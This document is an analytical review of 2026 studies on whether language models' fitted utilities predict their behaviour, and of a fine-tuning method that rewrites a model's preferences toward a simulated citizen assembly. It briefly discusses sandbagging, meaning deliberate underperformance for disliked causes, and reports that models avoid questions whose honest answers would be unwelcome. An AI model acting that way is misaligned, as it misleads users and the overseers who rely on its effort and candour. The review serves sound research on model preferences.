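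Fine-tuning could change how often a model follows each of two opposite rankings with little effect on held-out accuracy. If the model went from following the reversed ranking 10% of the time to 30%, accuracy would fall only to about 97%, because the majority of 20 answers would still usually match the more common ranking. Average confidence would drop from 90% to 70%, so researchers would need to report both accuracy and confidence before and after training to see the change.

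## Testing whether fitted utilities predict what models do

A model could rank outcomes with perfect consistency and still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Every test described so far asks the model to choose, for example between two letters, two baskets of fruit or ten paintings. To test whether fitted utilities predict other behaviour, researchers have to measure preferences in one setting and observe the model in another. Two studies did this in 2026 and found that preferences strongly predict which causes a model recommends, but have little or no effect on how well it works when those causes stand to benefit.

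### Offering preferred outcomes as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They fitted Thurstonian utilities for each model in each of four domains. Three domains covered saving different numbers of lives, with one comparing people of various religions, one people from various countries, and one animals of various species. The fourth covered political policies, such as a nationwide ban on abortion or a larger child tax credit. Each domain had 136 to 168 outcomes. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out comparisons on average, and at least 88.9% in each of the 28 combinations of model and domain.

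The number of lives saved accounts for some of this accuracy. In every model's ranking for religion, the top three outcomes each save 1,000 people and the bottom three each save one. Comparing high and low outcomes in that domain therefore mostly tests an uncontroversial preference for saving more people. If a model works no harder to save 1,000 people than to save one, it is unlikely to work harder for a religion it only slightly prefers.

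The models then did four kinds of writing task: essays, grant proposal abstracts, postmortems (reports on what went wrong in an incident), and translations from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, with prompts that differed only in the outcome offered. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third of the same domain. Three other language models, which were not shown the outcomes, then judged which piece was better. Each judge compared the pair in both orders and could declare a tie, and the majority verdict counted.

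There were 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and domain, or 8,400 in all. The judges tied on 54% of them, which the researchers dropped. The high-utility piece won 51.2% of the rest, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The researchers also analysed each of the 28 combinations of model and task separately. They counted a combination as positive only if the whole confidence interval for its win rate, widened to allow for 28 tests, lay above 50%. No combination met this criterion.

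This criterion is strict. With ties dropped, a cell has about 138 comparisons on average, so the high-utility side would need to win roughly 64% of them. A model with a modest incentive effect could fail to meet it. The overall average of 51.2% is a much more sensitive measure, and it indicates that any overall effect across these models and tasks is small. Counting each tie as half a win would reduce that average to about 50.6%.

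### What did change the quality of the writing

A result this close to chance would mean little if the models couldn't vary their quality on these tasks, or if the judges couldn't see the difference. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three other contrasts with the same judging procedure. In the first, one prompt ended by urging the model to make the greatest possible effort. In the second, one prompt told the model that it was "world-class" at the task and the other that it was "skilled". All the prompts in these two contrasts promised funding for healthcare at a children's hospital. The third compared a harmful outcome, such as research into bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, with a competition with nothing at stake. The table gives the percentage of wins for the side named first.

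| Contrast | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations | All tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility v. low-utility outcome | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 (48.7–53.6) |
| Exhortation v. none | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 (71.8–81.8) |
| "World-class" v. "skilled" | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful outcome v. none | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 (35.7–45.3) |
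| High-utility outcome v. children's hospital | 45.3 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 49.0 | 48.6 (45.7–51.4) |

The exhortation met the criterion in 25 of the 28 cells, and the "world-class" prompt met it in 10. The exhortation also changed the text in ways that don't depend on the judges' opinions. It lengthened postmortems by 66 words on average, compared with about two words for a high-utility outcome. The researchers also tracked 59 features of the writing. When the prompt included the exhortation, 88% of them moved in the direction the judges favoured, compared with 52.5% for high-utility outcomes, which is about what chance would give.

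The result for harmful outcomes is harder to reconcile with the study's conclusion. Even with refusals removed, the models wrote worse when winning would fund something terrible, such as ethnic bioweapons. Ackerman's forum post about the study, *Do LLMs have desires*, describes preferences fitted to paired choices as behaviourally inert. But a model asked to rank outcomes would very probably put such weapons at or near the bottom. The researchers chose the harmful outcomes because developers had likely trained models to treat them as harmful, and did not fit utilities to them. So a strong dislike, whatever training produced it, may well affect writing quality even though ordinary preferences don't.

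The main experiment shows weak signs of the same thing. Overall, the high side did not reliably win more often when the gap in utility between the two outcomes was wider. Each extra unit raised its odds of winning by 3%, with an interval from −7% to +14%. In the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps, though, the high side won 57.3%, more than in any other tenth. Ackerman's post traces this to the policy domain, where models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low. The high side also did best on grant abstracts, the task where harmful outcomes lowered quality most. With four tasks and ten groups, patterns like these can easily arise by chance. Fitting utilities to the harmful outcomes as well would show whether quality falls gradually as outcomes get worse or drops only for those that training has marked as forbidden.

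### Advice, refusals and accuracy

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of behaviour in five frontier models from two unnamed companies. The researchers, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had the models compare 72 "entities" to which people can donate, but they don't describe these further.

They measured preferences by asking each model which of two entities has the more positive impact on the world, five times for each of the 2,556 pairs. They also had each model rank 36 of the entities in a single answer. The two methods agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. As a check, the models also sorted the entities alphabetically, and those rankings were almost unrelated to the preference rankings.

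In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked the model which of two entities to give it to. Another asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities. A third would donate a $1,000 quiz prize to a named entity if the model answered the last question correctly. These questions came from BoolQ, a test in which the model reads a passage and answers true or false. The table shows how strongly each behaviour correlated with the model's preferences. For refusals, a positive number means that the model refused more often when the entity ranked lower in its preferences.

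| Model | Advice on pairs | Dividing $100,000 | Refusing to advise | BoolQ accuracy | Refusing BoolQ questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.15 | no refusals |
| B | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.55 | no refusals |
| C | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

The correlations for advice are almost as high as they could be, but the advice question is nearly the same as the one used to fit the utilities. If a model thinks one charity does more good than another, it will naturally recommend the first to a user who asks where to donate. We would expect the same from an honest adviser with no personal stake. When asked to divide $100,000, the model is even told to give more to the more useful entities. The correlations are therefore good evidence that the rankings are stable across conversations,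 but weaker evidence that models pursue goals.

Refusals are more interesting because nobody asked the models to treat entities differently. For this test, the researchers left out the opening statement of compliance they otherwise used to prevent refusals, and repeated each request up to 100 times until the model answered. Raising one entity's preference score by a standard deviation reduced the number of attempts needed by about a third of an attempt in Model A and by 15 to 20 attempts in Model D. Together, the two entities' scores explained 5% to 31% of the variation in the number of attempts, depending on the model.

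Controversy could explain some of this. If an entity is politically divisive, a model may rate its impact lower and also be more reluctant to recommend it, without the first causing the second. The stated reasons for refusing fit this explanation. In Models C, D and E, a need to stay neutral accounted for 27–30% of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of entities and 1–2% of those involving the most-preferred quarter. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish causation.

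For accuracy, the size of the effect matters more than the correlation. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least-preferred entities to 89.5% for its favourites, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation was still 0.64 because every entity came with the same thousands of questions, so even a tiny difference shows up consistently. Model B had a similarly small effect in the same direction. Model D did slightly worse for entities it preferred, but this was statistically significant only on a second, smaller set of questions. Under the standard the researchers set in advance, two models out of five counted as weak evidence of a general effect.

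The last experiment used 53 tasks from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench, all of which require several steps and tools. Slama and colleagues compared each model's five favourite entities with its five least favourite and found no significant differences, but they could have missed an effect as small as the one on BoolQ. On Cybench, each model had 400 attempts for its favourite entities and 400 for its least favourite. If the success rate were 80%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5.5 percentage points, even if all the attempts were independent. Slama and colleagues advise caution about these null results.

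Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, was part of the study's motivation, but according to a revised abstract from August 2026, the experiments don't measure it directly. A gap of 0.6 points on a reading test could arise because different names in the prompt slightly change how a model processes a passage, without any decision to help one cause less.

### Expressing a preference and being motivated by it

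The two studies agree once we separate these two roles. When a user asks where to donate, the answer is a choice between the entities, so the model only has to work out which one it rates higher and name it. In the writing competition, the outcome has no bearing on what a good essay says, so it could act as an incentive only by changing how well the model writes about something else. The model would have to recognise that a better essay makes the outcome more likely, be able to write a better essay than it otherwise would, and then write it.

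People usually work harder for outcomes they prefer, so it is easy to miss the distinction between having a preference and putting in more effort because of it. Someone who says she cares about giraffes will normally put in some effort when giraffes depend on it, and we would doubt her sincerity if she didn't. But a professional translator might rank charities without hesitation and still translate equally well for all of them. We couldn't infer her ranking from the quality of her work, but we would be wrong to conclude that she has none.

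Like a model's advice, the utility maximisation score reflects the preferences the model expresses, such as which painting it would save from a fire. A high score is therefore no reason to expect the model to work harder to save that painting.

A true utility maximiser might also pass the advice test and show no difference in the writing competition. Suppose that effort e raises the chance p(e) of winning but carries a cost c(e), such as a trained reluctance to write at length. The maximiser chooses the effort that makes

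p(e)[U(o) − U(none)] − c(e)

as large as possible, where o is the outcome on offer and U(none) is the utility if the sponsor funds nothing. If effort is free, the second term disappears, and the maximiser works as hard as it can for any outcome that is better than nothing. One giraffe or 1,000 people would get the same essay. Only an outcome worse than nothing would give it a reason to write badly.

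The exhortation result makes this an unlikely account of the models in the experiment. They wrote better when told to try harder, even though funding for the children's hospital depended on winning in both prompts. So they had been holding something back, which a maximiser that valued the hospital and paid nothing for effort would not do. If effort does have a cost, the maximiser should work harder for better outcomes, and the models didn't. (The exhortation could also work by telling a model what sort of essay the user wants, which would weaken this argument somewhat.)

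The formula also suggests a better experiment, which would add "the sponsor funds nothing" to the list of outcomes. The zero point of fitted utilities is arbitrary, so without this outcome they don't show which policies a model considers worse than no policy at all. With it, researchers could identify those policies and test whether the model deliberately loses competitions when winning would fund one of them, as a utility maximiser should.

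### Whether models avoid work

Some evidence suggests that effort has disutility for models, or something that functions like it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between a task and a version exactly twice as long, then do the one they chose. Half of the task types were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting numbers to Roman numerals, and half were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. With output length held constant, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. This difference grew with general capability, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and a statistically uncertain 0.58 among nine that don't.

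These choices have a small consequence, because the model must produce the text. The experiment records which tasks the models pick but doesn't compare how well they do them, so it doesn't show that a model works less hard on tedious tasks when it is given them.

Wang and colleagues also found a link between what models write freely and their forced choices. They asked models to write whatever they liked, and 84% of the resulting essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. They then constructed questions that would call for similar writing and had models choose between these and real questions from Quora. Nearly every model strongly preferred the constructed questions. The models may produce this kind of writing most readily, which would explain both results without assuming that they like it.

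All 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The average effect is equivalent to choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time. This may matter more to users than any effect on essay quality, because an assistant that can choose its work could avoid giving bad news. However, the finding depends on labels that the models themselves assigned, and the models agreed only moderately on them.

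### Disbelief, training and limited control

The models in the writing competition may not have believed the story, since it is not very plausible that a sponsor would save one cockroach if an essay won. One commenter on Ackerman's post raised this objection. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes did change the writing when they appeared in the same kind of prompt. He also reported that models reasoning aloud took the scenario at face value much more often than they questioned it, as judged by two other models.

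His first point is useful evidence that the models took in the outcome, but not that they believed it. Models trained to avoid helping with bioweapons may hold back even when the request is obviously fictional. His second point is better evidence, though it covers only what models write down. Another commenter suggested a more natural set-up, in which a student needs help to pass a course that leads to a career saving pandas. That would be easier to believe, but the stakes would be smaller and the link between the essay and the pandas much weaker.

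A simpler explanation is that models may have learned to give every user the same standard of work, because developers train them to be helpful to whoever asks. Slama and colleagues suggest this as one reason for their small effects. It would explain the good advice, the nearly constant accuracy and the exception for harmful causes, which models are trained not to help. It is also compatible with the exhortation result, since a model can give every user the same effort without giving its maximum effort.

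If training suppresses the influence of preferences, that influence might reappear in a model with less of that training, or in a situation where being helpful doesn't determine what to do. Slama and colleagues contrast this with the possibility that preferences are only learned associations that can produce a ranking but are too shallow to influence anything else. The two explanations predict the same results in both studies. Testing models before and after helpfulness training could distinguish them, but neither study includes models that have only learned to predict text. Ackerman sees no reason to expect such models to be better at acting on their preferences.

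A third possibility is that models can't raise their quality at will. The exhortation rules this out for the four writing tasks, at least when an instruction asks for better work. In the extra tests, according to Ackerman's post, a strong appeal for effort didn't improve scores on difficult science questions, competition mathematics or programming problems, so an incentive had little chance of doing so. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the models solved 57.7% of problems with a high-utility outcome at stake, 59.5% with a low-utility one and 57.3% with none. These figures can't show whether a preferred outcome motivates a model to do its best, but they count against deliberate underperformance for dispreferred outcomes, because a model can always do worse than its best.

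Limited reasoning probably doesn't explain this either. Slama and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum, and so did Zhou and Ackerman in their main experiment. But when Zhou and Ackerman repeated the essay task with reasoning switched on, high-utility outcomes still made no reliable difference.

### Stated and revealed preferences in the same models

Several other studies compare what models say they value with what they choose, but they often use "revealed" loosely. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares the general principles a model endorses with its decisions in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that telling a model it controls a runaway trolley only gives it a more vivid hypothetical question. On the distinction above, the endorsed principle and the scenario decision are both expressed preferences, so any gap between them comes from how the question is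 asked.

The format of the questions can affect how well a model's stated values predict its decisions. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, first from the model's abstract comparisons of the values and then from its decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. When both parts forced a choice, agreement between the two rankings varied greatly by model. Agreement rose when the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. A forced choice counts a weak preference as much as a strong one, so leaving out weak preferences produces a ranking that predicts decisions better.

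Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well brought the correlations close to zero or below for many models. Many models gave neutral answers so often that few decisions remained, and a ranking of 16 values based on a handful of choices is mostly noise, so the low correlations don't mean that the models' values have no influence.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses games in which choices affect the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It fits preferences to answers the model gives outside the games, then uses those preferences to predict decisions in the final round, where a player has no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

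The most exact comparison comes from *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout read descriptions of patients. The models estimated the probability of a disease and, separately, decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers inferred from these answers how heavily each model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm.

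Suppose a model cannot defer and diagnoses the disease whenever it assigns a probability above 20%. At 20%, a diagnosis is wrong four times as often as it is right, so this threshold implies that the model treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. If the model rates a missed case as only twice as bad when asked, its threshold should be 33%. This inference assumes that the model acts on the probabilities it reports, and the researchers checked that asking for them in other ways made little difference.

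Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions were fairly consistent with some set of costs, but every model had trouble stating those costs. The inferred costs described the decisions substantially better than the stated ones. The models also had trouble adopting costs that a user specified in the prompt. The decision was the task itself, so the models needed no outside incentive, but their accounts of their own preferences were still unreliable.

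## Rewriting a model's preferences to match a simulated citizen assembly

Most of the studies so far measured language models as their developers released them, so they don't show whether decision structure survives a change in preferences. Mazeika and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to bring the forced-choice answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model from Meta, closer to the votes of a simulated citizen assembly, then measured the model again. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its utility maximisation score, the share of open questions on which it names its own highest-utility option, fell from 36.6% to 30.0%.

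The researchers infer from the small fall in the score that the training "maintains the model's usage of underlying utilities". The rise in agreement is well supported, but this inference is much weaker. The fall could be due to chance. If it is real, it could mean either that the new preferences carried over to the model's open-ended answers or that they didn't, depending on how the researchers calculated the score.

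### The simulated assembly

In a real citizen assembly, organisers choose members by lot so that they resemble the population, and the members discuss a contentious issue and try to reach a consensus. Mazeika and colleagues think such an assembly would be a good source of values for an AI. Their simulation also chooses citizens by lot, but the citizens only vote, without any discussion, even though the overview figure mentions reaching consensus.

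For each question, the researchers draw six citizen profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey. Each profile gives a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. They then make each citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability, regardless of the rest of the profile, so there are no independents. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family, plays each citizen and votes for one of the two outcomes. If four citizens choose x and two choose y, the assembly's preference for x is 4/6, or 67%.

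The researchers prompt the model to stay true to the citizen's biases and to speak with a fitting accent, though the accent is unlikely to affect a vote. They tell simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views, but they tell Republicans, "When your Political Party is Republican, do not assume moderate ideologies." They don't explain this asymmetry. They may have wanted to offset the model's own leanings, but it makes the assembly's political centre depend partly on how they worded the prompt.

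Mazeika and colleagues do not report comparing these votes with those of real people. *Artificial Utopia* (2025), which discusses several ways to simulate citizen assemblies, calls empirical validity perhaps the greatest methodological challenge. It also describes language as central to a group's emotional and power dynamics. A simulation without discussion leaves these dynamics out. Mazeika and colleagues list using language models in place of people as a limitation and call the experiment a proof of concept.

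Any target that differs from the model's own preferences would do for studying decision structure, so the assembly doesn't have to be realistic. The target's coherence matters more, and the votes are noisy because each question goes to a new group of only six voters. If 60% of all possible citizens would choose x over y, six of them will produce a majority for x 54% of the time, a tie 28% of the time and a majority for y 18% of the time. On a question that splits citizens purely by party, one side will win 69% of the time just because of who was drawn.

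The majorities could therefore form cycles even if every citizen's preferences were coherent and so were the majorities of the whole population. Mazeika and colleagues don't report how well a utility function fits the assembly's votes. If the fit is poor, a model that reproduced the votes faithfully would become less coherent because of the target, not because of fine-tuning itself.

### The two training losses

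Mazeika and colleagues selected 12,746 questions about pairs drawn from 373 outcomes. They trained the model on 10,196 of the questions, going through them twice, and kept the other 2,550 for testing.

Training minimised the sum of two losses. The utility loss compares the model's answers with the assembly's votes:

L_utility = average over questions of [−p log P(x) − (1 − p) log P(y)]

Here p is the share of citizens who chose x, and P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities that the model gives to the letters for x and y. The loss is smallest when P(x) equals p, so the model learns how divided the citizens were as well as which side won. If the citizens vote four to two for x, the loss is 0.64 when the model chooses x 67% of the time, 0.69 when it chooses x 50% of the time and 1.03 when it chooses x 95% of the time. A model that agrees too confidently with the majority can therefore do worse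 than one with no preference.

The other loss keeps the rest of the model's behaviour in place. It uses Magpie-Pro-300k, a dataset of ordinary instructions and responses that a chat model generated, and it measures how far training has moved the model's hidden states:

L_LM = average over texts t of Σₗ ‖hₗ(t) − hₗ⁰(t)‖²

hₗ(t) is the hidden state at layer l after training, and hₗ⁰(t) is the original model's hidden state for the same text. The researchers also froze the output layer, which turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next piece of text. If the penalty is zero on some text, the model's predictions for that text are therefore exactly what they were before training. The researchers write that this arrangement preserves performance, but they give no figures for it.

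The researchers present preference rewriting as a way to "directly reshape the underlying preference structures", in contrast to methods that only modify behaviour. But the utility loss depends only on the probabilities of two letters, "A" and "B", and the researchers later use the same letters to measure the model's preferences. Measured preferences would therefore shift towards the assembly's whether the training changed the model's underlying preferences or only how it answers "A" or "B" questions.

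The two losses together favour the shallower change. A model would minimise both by giving the assembly's answers to forced-choice questions and behaving exactly like the original everywhere else. An open question about which painting to save from a fire looks much more like an ordinary instruction than a forced choice. Nothing in the objective rewards the model for applying its new preferences to such questions, and the penalty on hidden states discourages it. Training often has effects well beyond the examples used, so some of the new preferences may have carried over anyway. The experiment would have tested this more fairly without the penalty, or with several different weights on it.

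### What the agreement figures measure

The rise from 73.2% to 90.6% means that the model disagreed with the assembly's majority on about 240 of the 2,550 test questions, down from 683. The standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, so chance can't explain it. (The researchers don't say how they scored questions on which the citizens tied.)

The original model already agreed with the assembly on nearly three quarters of the questions. Some of that agreement must come from easy choices, such as a free apartment over a global catastrophe. Some may come from using another Llama model to cast the votes, since Mazeika and colleagues found that different language models tend to have similar utilities. They could have measured how much the citizen profiles contributed by having Llama-3.3-70B vote on the same questions without a profile.

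The two figures also limit how much the model's preferences can have changed. If each question has one right answer, at least 17.4% and at most 36.2% of the model's answers changed. The maximum would require the model to have corrected every answer it originally got wrong (26.8% of the total) and to have switched to a wrong answer on about one in eight of the questions it originally got right (9.4% of the total). So between 64% and 83% of its answers to the test questions stayed the same. "Rewriting" is a strong word for a change of that size. The size also matters for the utility maximisation score, because a model that keeps most of its preferences will keep many of its favourite options too.

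The test questions were new to the model, but each outcome in them had appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the model had plenty of chances to learn where it stood in the assembly's ranking. Success on the test shows that the model learned something like a ranking and not just a list of answers. It doesn't show that the model would share the assembly's preferences among outcomes it has never compared. To test that, the researchers would have had to keep some outcomes out of all the training questions.

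Some of the test questions may not have been new either. For 373 outcomes, the default limit of 2N log₂ N comparisons is 6,373, and the total number of questions, 12,746, is exactly twice that. Most likely, the researchers asked about each of 6,373 pairs in both orders and counted each order as a question. If they then split the questions at random, about 80% of the test questions would have appeared in training with the options swapped. If they kept both orders of each pair together, none would have. Both methods give 10,196 training questions and 2,550 test questions, so the published numbers don't show which one they used.

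Noise in the votes, by contrast, limits the agreement any model can reach. If 60% of possible citizens favour an outcome, a model that always chooses it would match only 75% of the majorities among six voters, excluding ties. With 80% support, it would match 98%. An agreement of 90.6% may therefore be close to the best any model could do. One could estimate the limit by drawing a second set of citizens for each test question and measuring how often the two majorities agree.

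### The shift in policy preferences

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities for 150 US policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. They did this for several language models, the rewritten Llama, and politicians simulated by Llama-3.3-70B. They then plotted the results in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The horizontal axis accounts for 74.0% of the variation and separates left from right. Most of the language models lie close together, which the researchers connect with earlier reports of left-leaning bias. The rewritten Llama lies apart from this cluster, and they describe its political bias as "visibly reduced" but give no number for the shift.

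The plot is the best evidence for the paper's claim that the new preferences extend "to scenarios beyond the training distribution". Its strength depends on whether the 373 training outcomes included any of the 150 policies, which the paper doesn't report. The paper's main list of outcomes does contain some policies, including a national carbon tax. The policy questions also use the same "A" or "B" format as the training, so the shift is not evidence that the model would give different political advice in conversation.

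A model that ends up near the political middle may have acquired a moderate's views, with clear preferences for some policies over others, or it may have stopped preferring either side's policies. A model that answered policy questions at random would also appear between the parties, because its utilities would be unrelated to the divide between left and right. The training could weaken the model's preferences in this way, because when Democrats and Republicans disagree about a pair of policies, half the simulated citizens vote each way on average, and the loss trains the model to answer 50–50. Comparing the model's average confidence on the policy questions before and after training would show how much of the shift came from weaker preferences. An assembly with equal numbers from both parties also puts the target near the middle by construction, so the shift shows that the training worked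 but doesn't show that the resulting views are fair.

### The size of the fall in the utility maximisation score

A fall from 36.6% to 30.0% is 6.6 percentage points. Whether that is a lot depends first on the number of open questions, which Mazeika and colleagues don't report. If the scores before and after training came from independent samples of N questions each, the standard error of the difference would be

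√((0.366 × 0.634 + 0.300 × 0.700) / N)

The table gives the result for several values of N, with standard errors in percentage points.

| Questions | Standard error | Size of the fall in standard errors | 95% interval for the true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 1.0 | −19.6 to +6.4 |
| 213 | 4.6 | 1.4 | −15.5 to +2.3 |
| 400 | 3.3 | 2.0 | −13.1 to −0.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 3.1 | −10.7 to −2.5 |

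With 100 questions, we would often see a fall this large even if nothing had changed, but with 1,000 it would be unlikely to happen by chance. The table includes a row for 213 because, if the researchers scored the same number of answers before and after training, that is the smallest number that can give both 36.6% and 30.0% after rounding (78 and 64 answers). However, they may have asked each question several times. Ten answers to one question carry less information than answers to ten different questions, so the result could be only as precise as one from a much smaller sample.

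The researchers presumably used the same questions both times, which would usually make the comparison more precise. For example, if 20% of 100 questions changed between hit and miss, the standard error would be 4.4 points instead of 6.6. They could calculate the actual standard error from their records. They state in their conference checklist that most of the major results come with confidence intervals, but they give none for either score in the text. An interval would still cover only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. They report one training run on one model, and another run with the training questions in a different order might have produced a different score.

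With 213 independent questions, the data would be compatible with a true fall of 15 points, over 40% of the original score, so an interval this wide does not support the view that the score was preserved.

The fall also looks larger after subtracting the score a model would get by picking at random. If every question had ten options, chance would be 10%, and the model's advantage over chance would have fallen from 26.6 points to 20.0, a loss of a quarter. With five options per question, the loss would be 40%, and with four, 57%. The raw score fell by only 18%, which is presumably why "mostly preserved" seemed a fair description, but we can't tell whether it is fair without knowing how many options each question had.

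### Old utilities or new ones

After training, a model's open answers can be compared with the utilities fitted before training, to test whether it still names its former favourites, or with utilities fitted afterwards, to test whether its open answers agree with its current forced choices. The researchers' inference requires this second kind of agreement.

The paper doesn't say whether the utilities were refitted to the rewritten model for the open questions. Refitting is the natural reading, because the paper defines the score in terms of the model's own highest-utility answer, and the policy plot shows that some utilities were fitted to the rewritten model.

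Even if the model has new utilities, an unchanged score might reveal little about the effect of rewriting preferences. The one published question is about paintings, and none of the training outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues describe are. If training left the model's preferences among paintings unchanged, its forced choices and open answers would stay the same, and so would the score. The penalty on hidden states makes this more likely, since it keeps the model's responses to ordinary instructions close to the original. Such a result would show that training on subjects like kayaks and carbon taxes doesn't change the model's preferences among paintings, but not whether a model acts on new preferences when it has them.

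The paper also doesn't report whether the rewritten model was still coherent, as it gives no average confidence, cycle rate, held-out accuracy or expected utility loss for it. The 90.6% agreement measures how well the assembly's votes predict the model's choices, whereas held-out accuracy measures how well the model's own fitted utilities predict them. If the assembly's majorities followed a single ranking, that ranking would predict about 90.6% of the model's choices on the test questions, so a ranking fitted to the model itself should do roughly as well or better. But nobody has reported how coherent the assembly was, so we don't know whether this condition holds.

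Measuring coherence again would have taken little work compared with the rest of the project. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses a simpler check, testing whether fitted utilities rise with the number of lives saved within each religion, country or species. A rewritten model should pass that test whatever the assembly's views of the groups.

Researchers would also need to watch for changes in how the model answers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, a reply that is neither "A" nor "B" counts as half a vote for each option. Under that rule, a small model that sometimes ignores the instructions will look less decisive than it is. Training it on thousands of one-letter answers would remove those replies and make it look more decisive, even if its preferences stayed the same.

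### What a lower score could mean

Suppose the fall is real and the researchers did refit the utilities. At least three things could have caused it.

Training the model to match divided votes may have made its utilities noisier, so that it chooses less consistently between outcomes, in open answers as well as forced choices. The Thurstonian agent in the earlier example names the best of three options 81% of the time. If its variances rose from 0.5 to 2, it would do so only 59% of the time, even though its ranking would be the same and it would still pick whichever option it valued most at that moment.

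Alternatively, the new preferences may exist only in the "A" or "B" format. Wherever the favourite had changed, the model would then pick the assembly's favourite in forced choices and its own old favourite in open answers. Preferences can also depend on how a forced choice is worded. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter reran part of the study with questions that stated both consequences of each choice, so that saving one group meant the other died. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities. A fine-tuned model could likewise follow the assembly under the wording used in training and return to its old preferences under another.

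The researchers want to rule out the last possibility, that the model still has stable preferences but they influence its open answers less. The model might instead name the most famous option more often, or the first one it recalls. This would be a change in decision structure. In a sense, noisier utilities would also be such a change, but a milder one, because the choices would still depend on the preferences in the same way.

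*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) describes the same difficulty for fine-tuning in general. When a behaviour becomes less common after training, the training may have removed the mechanism behind it, built a competing one, made the model enter the relevant internal states less often, or weakened the effect of those states on the output. Measurements of the output alone can't distinguish these cases. The paper proposes identifying the internal representation that supports a behaviour, checking by intervention that it affects the output, and tracking it through training.

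Mazeika and colleagues' linear probes could serve for a first attempt. These probes estimate the utility of an outcome from the model's hidden states when it reads that outcome alone. The researchers could train a probe on the original Llama and apply it to the rewritten one. If the probe still recovered the old ranking while the forced choices followed the assembly, the training would seem to have changed how the model turns its evaluations into answer letters, but not the evaluations themselves. If it recovered the new ranking, the training would seem to have changed the evaluations too. If it recovered neither, the result would be harder to interpret, because training might have moved the information to where the old probe can't detect it. This would also be a demanding use of the method, since the probes did less well in small models than in large ones.

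### A test that separates the explanations

A simpler test needs only the model's answers. It uses open questions for which training changed the model's top-ranked option, and counts how often the model names the old option and how often it names the new one. The options should be outcomes from the training set. For example, a user could mention in ordinary conversation that a friend is giving away a kayak, a horse or a cloud storage account, and ask which the model would take.

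All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers write 200 such questions with five options each, and fit utilities before and after training. The favourite changes on 80 questions and stays the same on the other 120. Before training, the model's answer matches its favourite at that time on 30 of the 80 and 44 of the 120, for a score of 37%. On 14 of the 80, its answer is already the option that becomes its favourite after training. The table shows three possible results after training.

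| Result (invented numbers) | Old favourite, of 80 | New favourite, of 80 | Unchanged favourite, of 120 | Score with old utilities | Score with new utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 14 | 44 | 37% | – |
| New preferences carry over fully | 14 | 30 | 44 | 29% | 37% |
| Only "A" or "B" answers change | 30 | 14 | 44 | 37% | 29% |
| New preferences carry over with less influence | 16 | 24 | 36 | 26% | 30% |

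A drop from 37% to about 30% has three possible explanations. If the score was calculated with the new utilities, the drop could mean that the new preferences appear only in forced-choice questions, or that they extend beyond those questions but preferences now matter less. If it was calculated with the old utilities, the drop would mean that the rewriting succeeded completely. Readers therefore can't tell whether the rewriting worked from the score alone or from the phrase "mostly preserved".

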